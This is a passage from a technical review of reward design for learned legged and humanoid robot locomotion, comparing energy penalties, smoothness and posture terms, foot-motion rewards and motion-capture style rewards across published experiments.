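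The three gaits also depended on training a separate policy for each speed. When a single policy was trained at random target speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at speeds where trotting wastes energy. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning several gaits at once. They addressed it by first training the general policy to imitate the three single-speed policies, then phasing the imitation out. Its gaits therefore depend partly on the three speeds the researchers picked.

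Liang and colleagues suspect the reward instead. Power rises with speed, so a fixed weight that suits slow walking may be wrong for running. They divided power by a measure of how far the robot moved and turned:

energy reward = exp(−absolute power / (1000 × forward speed + 500 × turning speed))

With this term, a single policy for the Unitree Go1 moved its feet one at a time up to about 0.4 metres per second. Above that speed it stepped with diagonal pairs, from about 1.1 metres per second it trotted, and above 1.7 it trotted with all feet briefly airborne. The energy term alone did not produce acceptable behaviour, and the reward also penalised collisions, abrupt actions and a tilted trunk.

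At around 1.5 metres per second, one energy-saving robot bounced and another trotted. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) penalised absolute power without dividing by distance, and their Unitree Go2 trotted at every speed, even the slowest. The robots and training methods differ, so the penalty formula may not be the only reason for the different gaits. Still, minimising energy does not seem to produce one particular gait at each speed.

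### Too little penalty and too much

Without an energy term, the A1 tapped, the Go1 bounced at all speeds, and the Go2 bounded, moving its front legs together and its hind legs together. All three robots still walked in simulation, though the A1 fell once, and all three gaits wasted energy.

Kordos and colleagues describe energy as a preference among the gaits a robot could use, which fits their results well. Adding the penalty cut the cost of transport from 1.18 to 0.28. It also lowered the difficulty of the terrain the robot mastered in simulation from 3.7 to 3.1 on their scale, and larger weights lowered it further. But on a physical course of two steps and a downward ramp, the robot trained with the penalty succeeded in four of five trials, while the robot trained without it succeeded in none. The robot trained without the penalty bounded, with no foot on the ground about a quarter of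 the time, so small timing errors upset it more. Here the energy penalty helped with sim-to-real transfer, which is a reason to use it even when battery life doesn't matter.

A very large energy weight can make a robot follow speed commands less accurately or stop moving. Liang and colleagues' Go1 walked well with a weight of 1, but with a weight of 1.5 it stopped moving whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 metres per second. Aractingi and colleagues tested eight weights on a simulated Solo12 at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second. With no penalty, the robot used 17.7 watts and missed the commanded velocity by 0.08 metres per second. At a weight of 4 it used 10.2 watts and missed by 0.15, and at 20 it used 5.5 watts and missed by 0.28. The researchers consider weights of 3 to 4 attractive and say that training fails above 10.

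According to *ECO* (2026), energy penalties often do little to reduce joint torque because designers keep them small to protect the main task, and their weights have no clear physical meaning. *ECO* therefore sets explicit limits on energy use while the policy learns to walk. A limit in physical units is easier to understand than a weight, but designers still have to choose it.

### Effort and pain in simulated humans

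If energy explains natural gait, a model of the human body should learn to walk like a person once it saves effort. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, tested this with four simulated bodies that had between 18 and 90 muscles. Their reward is

r = speed reward − effort − pain

The speed reward peaks at 1.2 metres per second, close to the speed at which people walk most economically. Effort combines the cube of muscle activity, abrupt changes in the signals to the muscles, and the number of muscles active at once. Pain combines the force with which a joint pushes past its normal limit and any force on a foot above 1.2 times body weight. *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2025), the published version, uses "pain" to mean mechanical loads that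 could cause injury.

With a large effort penalty at the start of training, the model learned to do almost nothing, so the researchers raised the penalty's weight only while the model was walking well and lowered it when walking got worse.

The gaits were partly human-like. Joint angles stayed within the normal human range for 67 and 73 percent of the gait cycle in the two simpler bodies, and for 50 and 43 percent in the two with 80 or more muscles. These figures come from the most human-like policy found across ten training runs, so a typical run would probably be less human-like.

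Penalizing effort alone was not enough, because without the pain terms the models could reduce muscle activity by forcing the knee backwards against its limit and standing on the locked leg. Removing the pain terms produced the least human-like gaits of all the ablations. Penalizing metabolic cost or cost of transport instead sometimes reduced muscle activity, but made the movements less human-like. The researchers suspect that energy is too weak a guide when the learning algorithm is free to find unusual solutions.

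The researchers chose the weights of the effort and pain terms by comparing the resulting gaits with averaged recordings of people, though the models never imitated a recorded walk. Because they tuned the reward to produce human walking, its success is weaker evidence for the energy theory than it first appears.

### Learning to walk downhill first

Choi and colleagues took their idea from passive walkers, machines that can walk down a gentle slope without motors. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with gravity tilted forward by 5 degrees, as if the flat floor sloped downhill. During this stage they also penalised positive power and gave a bonus for moving in the commanded direction at any speed within a broad band. They then gradually removed all three aids and finished training under normal gravity with an ordinary reward.

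The finished robot had a cost of transport 6.8 percent lower than a conventionally trained one at 0.5 metres per second, and 15.2 percent lower at 2.0, with no clear loss of accuracy. In ablations at 1.0 metre per second, the speed bonus alone made no significant difference. Adding the positive-power penalty to it lowered the cost of transport by 5.9 percent, adding the tilt instead lowered it by 2.1 percent, and using all three lowered it by 9.7 percent. When the researchers kept the tilt and the power penalty but dropped the speed bonus, some robots moved on one leg and missed the commanded speed badly, while others used considerably more energy. Keeping the tilt throughout training doubled the cost of transport at 2.0 metres per second.

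All of these robots finished training with the same reward, which included a small penalty on absolute power. At 1.0 metre per second, the conventionally trained robot used about 147 watts. With a weight of 0.00002, its penalty was 0.003 per step, compared with a reward of up to 1 for keeping the right speed. The temporary penalty on positive power would have been about 0.05, or about 18 times as much. Part of the benefit may therefore come from penalising energy more heavily for a while, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the penalty's size from the effect of restricting it to positive power. Either way, the early training had a lasting effect, so the final reward does not fully determine how efficiently the robot walks.

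The hardware evidence is weaker. On the physical G1, the saving in forward walking was 4.5 percent, within the variation between trials. It rose to 16.3 percent when both robots were also rewarded for moving like recorded human walkers. The measurements leave out heat lost in the motors, so they don't show how much longer a battery would last.

### How far efficiency explains natural gait

Animal gaits also complicate the theory. Usherwood (2019), in *An extension to the collisional model of the energetic cost of support*, accepts that horses may choose gaits that minimise metabolic energy use but finds the trot puzzling, because landing on two feet at once seems to demand mechanical work that an animal could avoid by spreading out its footfalls. He proposes that trotting benefits animals with some body shapes because it keeps the trunk from pitching. *Collisional mechanics of the diagonal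 gaits of horses* reports one measure of cost for dogs, based on the angle at which the body meets the ground. It is 0.21 for trotting, 0.03 for walking and 0.06 for galloping, so a dog that minimised it would hardly ever trot.

Simulations more easily reproduce the speed at which an animal starts running than the gait it then uses. In *Muscle-Driven Predictive Physics Simulations of Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Horse*, a model horse switched from walking to running near the speed expected for its size. But it usually changed to a pace, in which the legs on the same side move together, or to a gait like the tölt of Icelandic horses, rather than to the trot that most horses use.

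Some animals may change gait for reasons other than saving energy, and *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions* proposes that avoiding falls is an important one. In the animal data it uses, the energy curves for walking and trotting in domestic dogs do not cross, so there is no speed at which a dog should switch between them to save energy. In Kordos and colleagues' robots, the gait that used less energy was also less likely to lead to a fall, which suggests that the two explanations overlap. Saving energy seems to be a good reason for an animal to change gait with speed, but it doesn't seem to predict well exactly which gait the animal will choose.

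### Why should efficiency come first?

Even if saving energy fully explained how animals move, a designer would still need a separate reason to make a robot save energy. Fu and colleagues argue that evolution favours economical movement because moving uses much of an animal's energy. A robot next to a charger doesn't face that pressure, but its designer may still want cool motors, a longer range or reliable transfer to hardware. Aractingi and colleagues give safety and saving energy as their reasons. How much these goals matter depends on what the robot is for. Schumacher and colleagues removed the effort penalty when they trained their models to sprint, because energy matters less in a short burst of maximum speed.

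The weight on the energy penalty encodes a preference even when the task stays the same. With a weight of 3, the Solo12 robot uses almost 7 watts less power but misses the commanded velocity by an extra 0.06 metres per second. The robot's mechanics roughly determine how much accuracy it loses for a given power saving, but someone who needs accurate speed could reasonably reject that trade.

Efficient gaits are often quieter and more comfortable too. Without the energy penalty, the Go2's peak foot forces were 35 percent higher and its body shook up and down much more. A designer who wants a quiet robot or a gentle ride might therefore write the same penalty as one who wants efficiency. At higher speeds these goals can conflict. The A1's bounce was the efficient gait at 1.5 metres per second, but a trot would probably be better for a robot carrying a tray of glasses, even though it wastes some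 energy.

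## Penalties on smoothness, posture and foot motion

Fu and colleagues produced energy-efficient walking with a single energy term, and five quantities that other teams penalise fell during training even though the reward didn't include them. Most designers still write separate penalties for how abruptly the joints move, how the robot holds its torso and what its feet do. An instruction to walk at 1 metre per second doesn't specify any of these, so designers can follow their own taste, but they also have practical reasons for the penalties.

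Several teams have published their rewards in enough detail to compare. *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a Unitree A1 to follow instructions in ordinary language. *PGTT* (Ntagkas, Kiourt and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) taught a Go2 to climb stairs, and *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) taught a Go2 with an arm on its back to keep working after a motor fails. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues, 2024), the humanoid Digit walked more than four miles of hiking trails. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the Go2 with wheels for feet.

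| Term | What the formula measures at each step | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | Sum over joints of (new command − previous command)² | −0.005, Tang and colleagues; −0.01, Ntagkas and colleagues |
| Joint acceleration | Sum over joints of acceleration² | −0.00000025, Zhong and colleagues |
| Upright torso | (Horizontal part of gravity, as measured in the torso's frame)² | −0.2, Ntagkas and colleagues; −0.5, Radosavovic and colleagues |
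| Default pose | Distance of the joints from a chosen posture, squared or absolute | −0.5, Ntagkas and colleagues; −0.03, hips only, Tang and colleagues |
| Foot clearance | Sum over feet of (desired height − actual height)² | −30, Zhong and colleagues |
| Foot slip | Sum of (horizontal speed)² over feet on the ground | −0.04, Zhong and colleagues |
| Air time | Sum over feet of (seconds in the air − 0.5) | 1.0, Ntagkas and colleagues, for a rival design |
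| Left-right symmetry | 1 − (time this foot has led ÷ time the other foot led before), if positive | −0.25, Radosavovic and colleagues |

A weight is hard to interpret without the units of the quantity it multiplies. The weight on joint acceleration is tiny, but it multiplies a squared value that can be very large. If a joint's speed changes by 1 radian per second within the 0.005-second step that Zhong and colleagues use, its acceleration is 200 radians per second squared. The square of 200 is 40,000, and the resulting penalty is 0.01.

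Anyone who infers preferences from a published reward table should also check its signs against the code or the robot's behaviour. Tang and colleagues list a weight of −0.5 on a reward for not turning, which would favour spinning, but their A1 robot walked straight, so the sign is probably a misprint. Zhong and colleagues print +4 for excessive force on the feet, and Ntagkas and colleagues print +0.1 for foot slip in two rival designs. In these cases, the code may apply the minus sign elsewhere.

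### Two meanings of smooth

Rudin and colleagues penalise changes in the joint commands (the action rate), along with torque, joint acceleration and collisions, to get "smoother, more natural motion". Tang and colleagues penalise the action rate for the sake of the physical robot. Both reasons make sense, since abrupt commands are hard on the hardware and make a robot look jittery.

Neither reason determines the formula. Suppose one joint makes a wide sweep, with a command that grows by 1 at every step, while another trembles, with a command that alternates between 0 and 0.1. By the action-rate formula, the sweep costs 1 per step and the tremble costs 0.01. Matsuzawa and colleagues add a different penalty, which they call action curvature:

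|change in the change of command| / (1 + (change of command)²)^(3/2)

This formula gives the sweep no penalty, because its command changes at a constant rate, and gives the tremble a penalty of about 0.2. A designer who wants slow, gentle movement would penalise the action rate, while one who minds only vibration would penalise the curvature. Zhong and colleagues penalise both. A designer who wanted a robot to dodge quickly or dance with sharp movements could reduce both weights and accept more wear.

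### How to hold a body

Upright-torso terms measure tilt by the horizontal part of gravity in the torso's own frame, which is zero when the torso is level. At a tilt of 10 degrees, the horizontal part is about 0.17 of the whole, and its square is 0.03. The penalty for that tilt is 0.006 per step in Ntagkas and colleagues' reward, 0.015 in Radosavovic and colleagues', and 0.15 in Zhong and colleagues' if the robot is supposed to be level. All three rewards give up to 1 for moving at the commanded velocity.

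Designers usually penalise torso tilt to keep the robot balanced, but they don't always want a level torso. Zhong and colleagues' robot has to lean so that its arm can reach things, so they penalise deviation from a desired tilt. A designer who wanted a humanoid to run like a sprinter could set the desired tilt forward.

To discourage bobbing up and down, Tang and colleagues give squared vertical speed a weight of −2, while Zhong and colleagues give it −0.02, although both give speed tracking a weight of 1. The robots do different jobs, which may account for some of the hundredfold difference.

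A default-pose penalty lets the designer choose a posture directly. It is a single term, but it includes a preferred angle for every joint it covers, and Ntagkas and colleagues also weight each joint separately. Radosavovic and colleagues apply such a term only to Digit's arms. Swinging an arm half a radian forward incurs a penalty of about 0.06 per step, while raising it sideways by the same angle incurs 1.25, which is more than the reward for perfect forward speed. The term therefore lets Digit swing its arms as people do but strongly discourages spreading them for balance. A designer who cared only about keeping the robot upright might not have penalized arm posture.

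Designers also choose how a robot should stand. In *FALCON*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to carry loads, pull carts and open doors. When the robot stands, they penalise it for having one foot ahead of the other, with a weight of −5. They say this and similar penalties prevent behaviour that is undesirable for sim-to-real transfer. They also measured how hard they could pull a standing robot before it lost its balance. A person would usually brace against such a pull with one foot forward, so another designer might have rewarded the stance that this penalty discourages.

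### Where the feet go

Ntagkas and colleagues compared three rewards for the same simulated Go2, with the same observations, network and terrain. One, which follows Rudin and colleagues, penalises the gap between a foot's height and a fixed target, multiplied by the foot's horizontal speed, so a foot has to be high only while it travels. Another, which they call Wild after a 2022 controller, gives a small bonus when a swinging foot is above the highest ground nearby.

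One design assigns each leg a repeating cycle in which the foot should be on the ground for the first half and in the air for the second. A smooth curve sets the foot's target height throughout the cycle, and its peak is higher when the ground around that leg is more uneven. The reward for each foot is exp(−(height error)² / 0.05), so a foot that is 10 centimetres off target still receives 0.82 if the heights are in metres. The robot also loses reward if a foot touches the ground when it should be swinging.

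On scattered obstacles between 2 and 9 centimetres high, 84.8 percent of robots with the clock design finished without a failure, compared with 75.6 percent for Wild and 70.2 percent for the design based on Rudin and colleagues. All three designs are meant to keep the robot from tripping, so their different clearance terms seem to reflect different engineering ideas more than different preferences. The clock leaves more room for taste, because a designer could choose a different rate or different offsets between the legs, which would change the rhythm and order of the footfalls.

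Nearly every designer dislikes foot slip, which wastes energy and can lead to a fall. Matsuzawa and colleagues penalise it on rough ground, with a weight of −0.1, but not on flat ground. A designer who wanted a robot to skate could reward slip instead.

The air-time term depends more clearly on taste. With a threshold of half a second, keeping a foot up for 0.7 seconds adds 0.2 to the term, and keeping it up for 0.3 seconds subtracts 0.2. A designer who liked short, quick steps could lower the threshold or remove the term.

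Radosavovic and colleagues use another formula, which at every simulation step rewards the time the foot has been in the air so far, up to the previous foot's air time or 0.75 seconds, whichever is shorter. In a steady gait, the total reward for a footstep grows with the square of its air time, so one footstep of 0.6 seconds earns twice as much as two of 0.3 seconds. A long footstep earns less after a short one than after another long one, which also discourages limping.

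Rudin and colleagues wanted longer steps because of how the steps looked. Radosavovic and colleagues give a practical reason for their extra terms. They write that rewards for the right speed and for not falling should be enough in principle, but their simulator doesn't model battery life, hardware damage or the full variety of real ground, so the extra terms partly make up for this.

### Task, transfer or natural motion?

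Tang and colleagues, unusually, label each of their eight terms with a purpose. They label speed tracking, turning and the pattern of footfalls as task terms. They label the penalties on action rate, rocking and bobbing "sim-to-real", and the penalties on collisions and on moving the hips away from their default position "natural motion".

Penalties that help transfer to real robots are hard to separate from those that make motion look natural. Tang and colleagues write that keeping the body stable narrows the gap between simulation and reality and also produces natural-looking gaits. They label the action-rate penalty as sim-to-real, while Rudin and colleagues list the same penalty as a way to get natural motion. Penalizing collisions can also serve both purposes, since a thigh hitting the ground looks clumsy and can crack a casing.

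The label for the hip penalty can depend on the robot. The A1 has the penalty for natural motion, but the Go2-W's hips overheated when they drifted outwards, so a penalty with the same formula could protect its motors.

Tang and colleagues also switch off the penalties on rocking and bobbing when the robot bounds, a gait in which the front legs move together and then the hind legs do. Bounding makes the body rock. The A1 still has to bound on real ground, which suggests that these penalties aren't strictly necessary for transfer. They seem to describe what a good trot looks like as well as what the hardware needs.

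The task label is easier to justify, but only because the researchers chose a job in which the robot has to put its feet down in the pattern the user's instruction calls for. For a robot that only has to reach a destination, the order of its footfalls would be a matter of style. Here, a language model translates the instruction into a footfall pattern. When a user typed that they were going on a picnic, the robot jumped up and down.

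A reward that doesn't mention gait may still favor a particular one. Rudin and colleagues point out that none of their terms depends on gait. But when Tang and colleagues first trained a robot with the ordinary rewards from such software, it seemed to learn only to trot, and they suspect the reward design was the cause. They did not publish an ablation of their eight terms, so we know from the labels what each term was meant to do, but not what effect it had.

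### What changes when a term changes

Under the manufacturer's controller, Matsuzawa and colleagues' Go2-W robot rolled with its wheels on the ground while its legs slowly spread and its hip motors worked harder. In an outdoor test, the hottest motor reached 84°C after 34 minutes, and the robot shut down. The researchers guessed that lifting the feet regularly would let the legs return to their original positions.

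They could not reward cool motors directly because heat builds up over tens of minutes and ordinary simulators don't model it. Instead, they made the training terrain easier, raised the friction and strengthened several penalties. They changed the weight on action curvature from −0.1 to −0.5 and the weight on uneven effort among the four legs from −0.01 to −0.03, and averaged the effort over a longer time. The new policy lifted each foot about twice a second while still driving the wheels. In the same outdoor conditions, the hottest motor levelled off at around 60°C, and the robot kept going for 51 minutes.

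To find out which changes mattered, they put individual settings back to their old values and trained three policies for each case:

| Setting returned to its old value | Result in three training runs |
|---|---|
| Uneven effort | Foot-lifting remained |
| Action curvature | One robot rolled on its wheels, and training collapsed in two |
| Both | All three rolled on their wheels |

Each case had only three shortened runs, but the runs with both settings gave consistent results. Together, the two terms changed the gait to fit the researchers' preference for a robot that lifts its feet and so keeps its hips cool.

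This preference would be hard to guess from the formula, because a stronger smoothness penalty made the legs move more. A designer who raised the same weight to make a wheeled robot look calm might be surprised when it started stepping. The gait also has drawbacks. Total squared torque rose by about 15 percent, even though the hips' share fell sharply. In simulation, at least 90 percent of the foot-lifting robots climbed stairs with steps of up to 7 centimetres, while the rolling policy reached that success rate on steps of up to 23 centimetres. Matsuzawa and colleagues use the rolling policy on stairs and the foot-lifting one everywhere else.

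Ntagkas and colleagues ran a more conventional ablation on simulated stairs with 7-centimetre steps, training each version five times. Removing the reward for following the clocked foot heights lowered the success rate from 83.4 to 75.5 percent. Removing the penalty for touching the ground during a swing lowered it only to 82.6 percent, and the middle ranges of the runs with and without that penalty overlap slightly. Neither change had much effect on speed tracking.

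The foot-height reward clearly helps the robot climb stairs. But the ablation defined success as finishing without a failure and did not measure how closely the feet followed the curve. The result supports the engineering reason for the term, but provides little evidence about whether the term conveys a human preference for a particular rhythm.

### Symmetry inside and outside the reward

Radosavovic and colleagues penalise the robot Digit when one foot leads for less time than the other did. A policy trained from scratch with a reward that included this penalty still walked very unevenly, lifting its left leg less and dragging it. Another policy first learned to imitate recorded walking, mostly from an earlier controller but also from people, and was then trained with the same reward on the same terrain. It walked well, with an even gait.

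The formula may be partly responsible. If the penalty applies at every time step, as published, it starts at 0.25 whenever a new foot takes the lead and falls to zero as that foot's time catches up with the other's. The average penalty is 0.125 when each foot leads for 1 second, but 0.104 when the left leads for 2 seconds and the right for 1. On its own, the term would slightly favour a limp. But other terms favour even steps, and the code may differ from the published formula.

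Designers can also encourage symmetry without any reward term. Tang and colleagues run their policy twice at each step, once on the real observation and once on its mirror image, then flip the second output back and average the two. They report that this made the movement much more natural and helped with transfer. Seo and colleagues use symmetry augmentation, in which the learning algorithm also trains on mirrored copies of the robot's experience. They used it to get a symmetric walk and found that it also sped up training.

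Symmetry is not always desirable. When one of their robot's legs fails, Zhong and colleagues reward the robot for moving the opposite, healthy leg towards the middle of the body, where it can carry more of the load. Users of Tang and colleagues' robot could ask it to pretend to limp, and it hardly moved the limping leg. Mirroring the policy doesn't prevent this, because it also turns an instruction to limp on the left into one to limp on the right.

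### Fewer than ten terms

Seo and colleagues think most long reward functions for humanoids are unnecessary. They argue that having more than twenty terms makes a reward function hard to tune and often makes training brittle. They add a term only when they need it, and write that their goal is "not to enforce a particular style". If they are right, the remaining terms might be close to what physics requires and reflect few of the designer's preferences.

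Their walking reward contains terms for speed and turning, a target for foot height, and a bonus for not falling. It also penalizes leaving a default pose, crossing the feet or not keeping them parallel, tilting the torso, and abrupt commands. It has no term for energy, joint acceleration, foot slip or air time. With nearly the same reward, the G1 and T1 robots both learned to walk on rough ground while being pushed in simulation, and policies for both ran on the physical robots.

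This is good evidence that these two robots can learn to walk without the missing terms. A designer who adds an air-time bonus to the G1's reward needs some other reason, such as preferring long steps or wanting to protect the motors.

However, designers who use fewer reward terms may enforce some of the same preferences through other parts of the training setup. Seo and colleagues end an attempt as soon as any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground, which has much of the effect of a collision penalty. They also use the robot's joint limits to restrict what the policy can command. The number of reward terms is therefore a poor measure of how much the designer has decided.

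The remaining terms also include choices about style. Most people walk with their toes pointing slightly outwards, so a designer who wanted a human-looking walk might not have asked for parallel feet. Radosavovic and colleagues' reward has no term for parallel feet and no default pose for the legs, and Digit still hiked, though its training prescribed paths for its feet and started from recorded walking. This suggests that a humanoid's need for these terms depends on the rest of its training, but it doesn't prove that the G1 could manage without them.

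Seo and colleagues show that their short list of reward terms is sufficient, but they don't test whether each term is necessary. They published no ablation of the terms and no comparison with a twenty-term reward under the same learning algorithms. They also say that natural behaviour can emerge from simple rewards, but their training curves for walking measure how well the robot follows the commanded speed, and nobody rated how the walk looked.

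Each policy takes only about 15 minutes to train, so researchers could partly settle the question by giving the G1 a more crouched default pose, or asking for toes that point outwards, and retraining it several times. If it walked just as well in the new posture, the original penalty would be passing on its designers' preference to the robot. If it kept falling, the original posture would be due more to the robot's mechanics.

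## Style rewards learned from motion capture

To define a human walk by formula, a designer would have to specify details such as how the heel lands, how the arms swing and how far the pelvis turns. Few people could do this, though most recognise a human walk at once. A style reward instead compares the robot's motion with recorded examples. Most examples come from motion capture, which records a performer's movements as clips, each a sequence of poses. The designer expresses a preference mainly by choosing the clips.

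### Following a clip pose by pose

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to copy individual clips. A counter called the phase runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and determines which recorded pose the character should have at each moment. The imitation reward measures how close the character is to that pose:

imitation reward = 0.65 × joint angles + 0.1 × joint speeds + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

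joint angles = exp(−2 × sum over joints of (angle error)²)

hands and feet = exp(−40 × sum over hands and feet of (position error)²)

The other two parts have the same form, with coefficients of −0.1 for joint speeds and −10 for the centre of mass. If one joint is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) off and everything else matches, the joint-angle part falls from 1 to 0.92, which lowers the reward by 0.05. If one hand is 20 centimetres from its recorded position, the hands-and-feet part falls to 0.20 and the reward drops by 0.12. The constants in the reward reflect their designers' view of which departures from the clip matter most.

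The same formula trained a walk, a cartwheel and a spinning kick, with only the clip changed. The clip influenced training through the starting poses as well as the reward, because the character started many of its attempts from poses in the middle of the clip. If it always started a backflip from standing, it would not discover that the landing earns reward until it had managed a good jump. Starting in mid-air lets it practise the landing straight away.

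Walking earned 98.5 percent of the highest possible return, a backflip 73 percent and a front flip 49 percent. Clips of people also worked on a simulated Atlas robot with almost four times the mass of the ordinary character. The robot walked about as accurately, but its spinning kick earned 48 percent, compared with 75 percent for the ordinary character. There was no motion capture for a Tyrannosaurus or a dragon, so those characters copied keyframe animation, in which an artist sets the important poses by hand.

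Pose-by-pose copying is inflexible, because a character that takes an extra step to avoid an obstacle no longer matches its motion clip. A system with many clips also needs a way to choose which one to follow at each moment.

### Passing as recorded motion

*AMP* (adversarial motion priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to match any particular pose. It trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish recorded movement from the policy's, and rewards the policy when the discriminator scores its movement as recorded.

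Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy controls the character for a while, and the software stores every transition, meaning a pair of consecutive states.
2. The discriminator gives each transition a score D, and a formula turns the score into a style reward.
3. The software draws a batch of transitions from the clips and another from the policy's recent attempts, and adjusts the discriminator so that its scores move towards 1 for the clips and −1 for the policy.
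4. The learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more task reward and style reward.

The discriminator minimises this loss:

loss = average of (D − 1)² over recorded transitions + average of (D + 1)² over the policy's transitions + gradient penalty

The gradient penalty is 5 times the average squared slope of D at recorded transitions. It stops the scores from changing too steeply around real examples, which would make training unstable. The style reward is

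style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

Suppose a movement makes up a share p of the recorded transitions and a share q of the policy's. Without the gradient penalty, the score that minimises the loss is D = (p − q)/(p + q). A movement four times as common in the clips as in the policy's behaviour therefore scores 0.6, and its style reward is 1 − 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.96. If the proportions are reversed, the score is −0.6 and the reward is 1 − 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.36.

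If the policy reproduced the clips perfectly, the discriminator would score every movement 0, giving a style reward of 0.75. The reward for a given movement depends on whether the policy currently makes it too often or too rarely compared with the clips. A penalty on tilting the torso, by contrast, stays the same throughout training. Because the style reward changes with the policy, it is hard to infer the designer's preferences from a trained discriminator, even with full access to the network.

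The total reward is again a weighted sum:

r = w_task × task reward + w_style × style reward

Peng and colleagues weighted the task and style rewards at 0.5 each for every task. Suppose one walker follows its command perfectly, for a task reward of 1, but gets only 0.36 for style, while a second gets 0.7 for the task and 0.96 for style. With equal weights, the second walker, which moves more naturally, scores higher, 0.83 to 0.68. With weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style, the first scores higher, 0.94 to 0.73.

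Replacing the motion-capture clips changed how a character performed the same kind of task, which is good evidence that the clips transmit a preference. The styles included a zombie walk and a stealthy walk. For these slow styles, the researchers fixed the commanded speed at 1 metre per second instead of varying it between 1 and 5, so the choice of style also limited the task.

### Four and a half seconds of a German Shepherd

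AMP began in computer animation, where a character's movements can't damage hardware. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested it on the Unitree A1, the small four-legged robot that Fu and colleagues had trained with an energy penalty. The motion capture clips totaled 4.5 seconds and showed a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. The style reward had a weight of 0.65, and the task reward, which covered only speed and turning, had a weight of 0.35.

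They compared this reward with the task terms alone and with a version of Rudin and colleagues' reward that had 13 hand-written style terms. The table gives the results in simulation, with speeds in metres per second.

| Commanded speed | Actual speed, dog clips | Actual speed, hand-written style | Actual speed, task only | Cost of transport, dog clips | Cost of transport, hand-written style | Cost of transport, task only |
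|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The robot followed its commands most accurately when trained with the task terms alone, but it did so by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which the researchers considered too dangerous to try on hardware. The style reward learned from dog clips stopped the vibration and lowered the cost of transport by 21 to 32 percent compared with the hand-written style terms. On the physical A1, the policy trained with this reward followed changing speed commands and steered through a course with sharp turns, at speeds that did not appear in the clips.

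Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot is efficient because it learned from the motion of a dog, whose gaits evolution has refined. This may be right, but the hand-written reward they used for comparison had only a tiny torque penalty and no term for power, so we can't tell whether the clips would do better than a good energy penalty. Training on clips of a limping or exhausted dog would have been a useful further test. If those clips also produced an efficient robot, the explanation would be smooth motion in general, not the dog's evolved gaits.

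The gaits are more clearly due to the clips. At 0.8 metres per second the robot paced, moving both left legs and then both right legs, and it changed to a canter when the command jumped from 1 to 2 metres per second. Fu and colleagues' A1 trotted at 0.9 metres per second and bounced at its highest speed. The two experiments differed in other ways, including their terrain, but an A1 can evidently either pace or trot at just under 1 metre per second.

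### Choosing whose movement to copy

Some designers want a style for its own sake. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025 by the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes how the company trained the walking controller of its Figure 02 robot. It lists heel strikes, toe-offs and arms that swing in time with the legs as attributes of human walking that ordinary training can miss. "We inject this preference into our learning framework", Figure writes, and it does so by rewarding the robot for mimicking recorded or prepared human walking trajectories. The reward also includes terms for speed, power use and robustness.

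Designers rarely say so plainly that a reward term encodes a preference. Figure doesn't say whose walking the trajectories record or what happens without the style term, so its statement is weaker evidence of how much the term shapes the robot's gait.

The choice of clips can also introduce preferences that nobody intended. Choi and colleagues also trained their Unitree G1 humanoid with a style reward, using 127 walking clips from AMASS, a large public collection of motion capture. The clips contained 42,398 transitions, or about 14 minutes of movement. With the style reward, the robot stood straighter, swung its arms more naturally and pushed off with its ankles. Without it, the robot kept its knees bent, and its ankles did about a tenth as much push-off work.

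All 127 clips show people walking forwards. The conventionally trained robot with this style reward followed sideways commands badly, and Choi and colleagues think the missing sideways clips may be one reason. It also failed to make progress in 16 percent of trials with forward commands, compared with almost none without the style reward. Their temporary training aids reduced the failure rate to about 5 percent. The discriminator treats any movement missing from the clips as unlike a human's, including sideways walking, which the designers presumably had no objection to.

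Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *T-GMP*, similarly object to using fixed sets of clips on difficult ground. A style reward based on ordinary walking penalises the movements a robot needs to keep its balance on a narrow beam. They therefore built each kind of terrain in a motion-capture studio, recorded people crossing it, and gave the discriminator a map of the ground along with the robot's movement. On simulated beams, their method succeeded in 97 percent of attempts, compared with 87 percent for ordinary AMP and 80 percent for a robot with no motion examples. When the robot walked down stairs, ordinary AMP did slightly worse than using no examples, succeeding in 83 percent of attempts compared with 86 percent.

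The robot in *T-GMP* stretches out its arms on a beam, as people do. The hand-written arm penalty for Digit, described earlier, strongly discourages this. The motion-capture recordings contained this useful habit, which someone writing an arm penalty might not have thought to allow. Guo and colleagues still needed a hand-written penalty for badly placed feet. Without it, success on descending stairs fell from 94 to 86 percent.

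Designers can select motion data down to a single gait cycle. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, return to following target poses because discriminators are difficult to train and may settle on only a few of the recorded movements. They usually take the second or third gait cycle from each recording, to avoid the parts where the person is speeding up or slowing down. They then smooth the cycle and blend it with cycles at other speeds to make a target for any command. This produces a steady, rather idealised walk. A designer who liked how people start and stop walking would have kept the parts that Han and colleagues discard.

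### Fitting a human movement to a robot

To train a robot on a clip of a person, designers have to convert the person's movement into positions for the robot's joints. This is called retargeting, and it requires them to decide which features of the movement to keep.

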